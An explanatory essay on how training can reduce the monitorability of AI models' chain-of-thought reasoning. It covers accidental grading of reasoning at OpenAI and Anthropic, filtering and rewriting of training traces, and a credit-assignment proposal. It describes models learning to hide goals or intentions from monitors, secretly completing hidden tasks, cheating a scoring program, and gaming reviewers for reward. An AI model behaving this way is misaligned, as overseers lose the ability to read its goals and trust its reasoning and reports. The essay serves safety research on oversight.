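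Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the tests that followed. OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't. The two kinds of grader disagreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on these scores. It also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain features of the reasoning, such as confidence. The amounts of training it tried did not change those features, and all but one experiment affected more samples than the accidents had.

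The monitorability tests come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outside researchers can now run much of the evaluation.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of the disclosure, mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised about deploying these models.

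The remaining doubt is about rare events. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be about 15 traces in every million. (The review gives 150, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 0.0015%.) The graders' average scores would hardly change, and the monitorability score might not either, yet the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals. Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach it this depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret.

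Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed such admissions at roughly 3%. If it did, a reader of the reasoning could probably still catch the model planning a harmful act. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals. The review adds that OpenAI's case relies partly on trust and would not convince someone who assumed the company was selecting favourable evidence.

Anthropic reported a larger exposure in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them involving computer use, office tasks or a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 8% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.5%, since neither number measures how much the reasoning changed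 the rewards.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where the model had to complete a hidden task without revealing it, it succeeded in 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This doesn't show that the error was responsible, since a more capable model might improve for other reasons. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make it worse at mathematics, which suggests that it wasn't encoding information in the exact wording.

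Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents of this kind at Anthropic. One was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, and the other was a case in Claude Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. Between the releases of those two models, Anthropic (2025) added a statement to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

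Redwood Research suggests that developers change the reasoning in a sample of traces, leave everything else alone, and check whether the reward changes. Inspecting 100 random reward calculations would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing an error that affected 8% of samples. Finding an error in 0.01% of samples would require automated testing on a far larger scale.

### Whether filtering carries the same risk

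Developers who avoid rewarding a model for its reasoning may still select reasoning for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the first stage, a judge model selected examples partly by their reasoning, and the model being trained learned to reproduce them. During reinforcement learning in the second stage, the judge scored the answers without seeing the reasoning.

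Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains the concern behind this separation with a story about a history teacher who graded students' accounts of how they did their homework. The students wrote what the teacher wanted to read.

A single filter puts less pressure on the reasoning than repeated rewards do. If the filter keeps a share $s$ of the traces, a habit that appeared in a share $f$ of the original set can appear in at most $f/s$ of the new one. A filter that keeps 80% can raise a habit from 1% of traces to at most 1.25%. If the developer retrains the worker and filters its new traces 20 times, the habit could grow by the same factor each time and reach about 87% of traces, since $1.25^{20}$ is about 87.

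That limit applies only to making something more common. A filter can remove a kind of trace completely in one pass. Suppose 100 traces use a forbidden shortcut and 90 of them admit it. A reviewer that recognises the shortcut only from the admission will discard those 90. The other 10 stay in the training set, where they show the student how to take the shortcut without mentioning it. A filter that detects the shortcut from the worker's actions would avoid this problem.

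Some developers filter this way. Anthropic says that some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, and that it used filters with access to those models' reasoning. It also says this chain of training on predecessors' transcripts goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Both Redwood posts warn that later models could inherit reasoning that is harder to monitor.

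A model can inherit other behaviour from a small share of the traces it is trained on. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers fine-tuned six models on traces, 1.2% of which contained an attempt to cheat the scoring program. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 updates. Keeping only the traces that truly solved the task prevented this. Nobody seems to have measured whether models inherit a habit of hiding intentions in the same way.

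Rewriting carries a further risk, because the student learns from text that a reviewer wrote to look correct. The correction replaces the record of the worker's mistake, so the student may learn to present clean reasoning regardless of how it reached its answer. The medical student model described earlier wrote more like an expert but made more factual errors. That experiment did not test whether the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Correcting an arithmetic step probably does less harm than removing a statement about the model's intentions, but this is also untested.

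A developer could investigate by training separate copies of one model on unfiltered traces, traces filtered only by answer, traces filtered by their reasoning, and rewritten traces. The developer could then compare the copies using the released monitorability tests, first after fine-tuning and again after giving each copy the same reinforcement learning. Until someone does this, keeping the original traces and a record of what the reviewer removed would at least make later checks possible.

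### Letting the reviewer divide the credit

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that a reviewer could make reasoning more honest. An automatic check first decides whether the final answer earns a reward. Reviewers from outside the worker's model family then read the trace and decide which steps contributed to the answer, and training reinforces only those steps. The reviewers can also rewrite the trace without the steps that didn't help.

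According to the proposal, reviewers can assign credit accurately only if the written steps reflect how the worker actually solved the problem. Honest traces would then produce better training, and honest reasoning would spread because it made the worker more capable. The worker would have nothing to gain by fooling the reviewers, because the answer determines the size of the reward and the reviewers only divide it up.

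The main objection is that a fixed total doesn't stop the worker from learning to please the reviewers. If a right answer earns a reward $R$ and the reviewers give step $s_i$ a share $w_i$ of it, training raises

$$R \sum_i w_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the worker gives to each step. Steps with a large share become more likely, whether or not they helped. Suppose the worker adds "let me verify this carefully" to a correct solution of the multiples problem, and the reviewers give that line half the credit. The total reward is the same as before, but the worker will write the line more often. It might even learn to make a deliberate mistake so that it can be seen correcting it.

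In one version of the proposal, every token in a useful step receives a reward, so a trace with more steps that look useful receives a larger total reward unless the developer rescales the rewards.

The method would also take a lot of computation, since it needs a written analysis of every training trace. The proposal would train only on steps that several reviewers agree on, but reviewers share many of their mistakes. It is also hard to tell from a trace which steps mattered. Some models, for example, corrected an error between their reasoning and their answer without noting the correction in the trace.

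The author planned to start with mathematical word problems but had no results when the proposal appeared. An early experiment could test the reviewers before any training. Researchers would delete the steps the reviewers gave the most credit, have the worker continue without them, and measure whether it reached the right answer less often than after deleting other steps of the same length.
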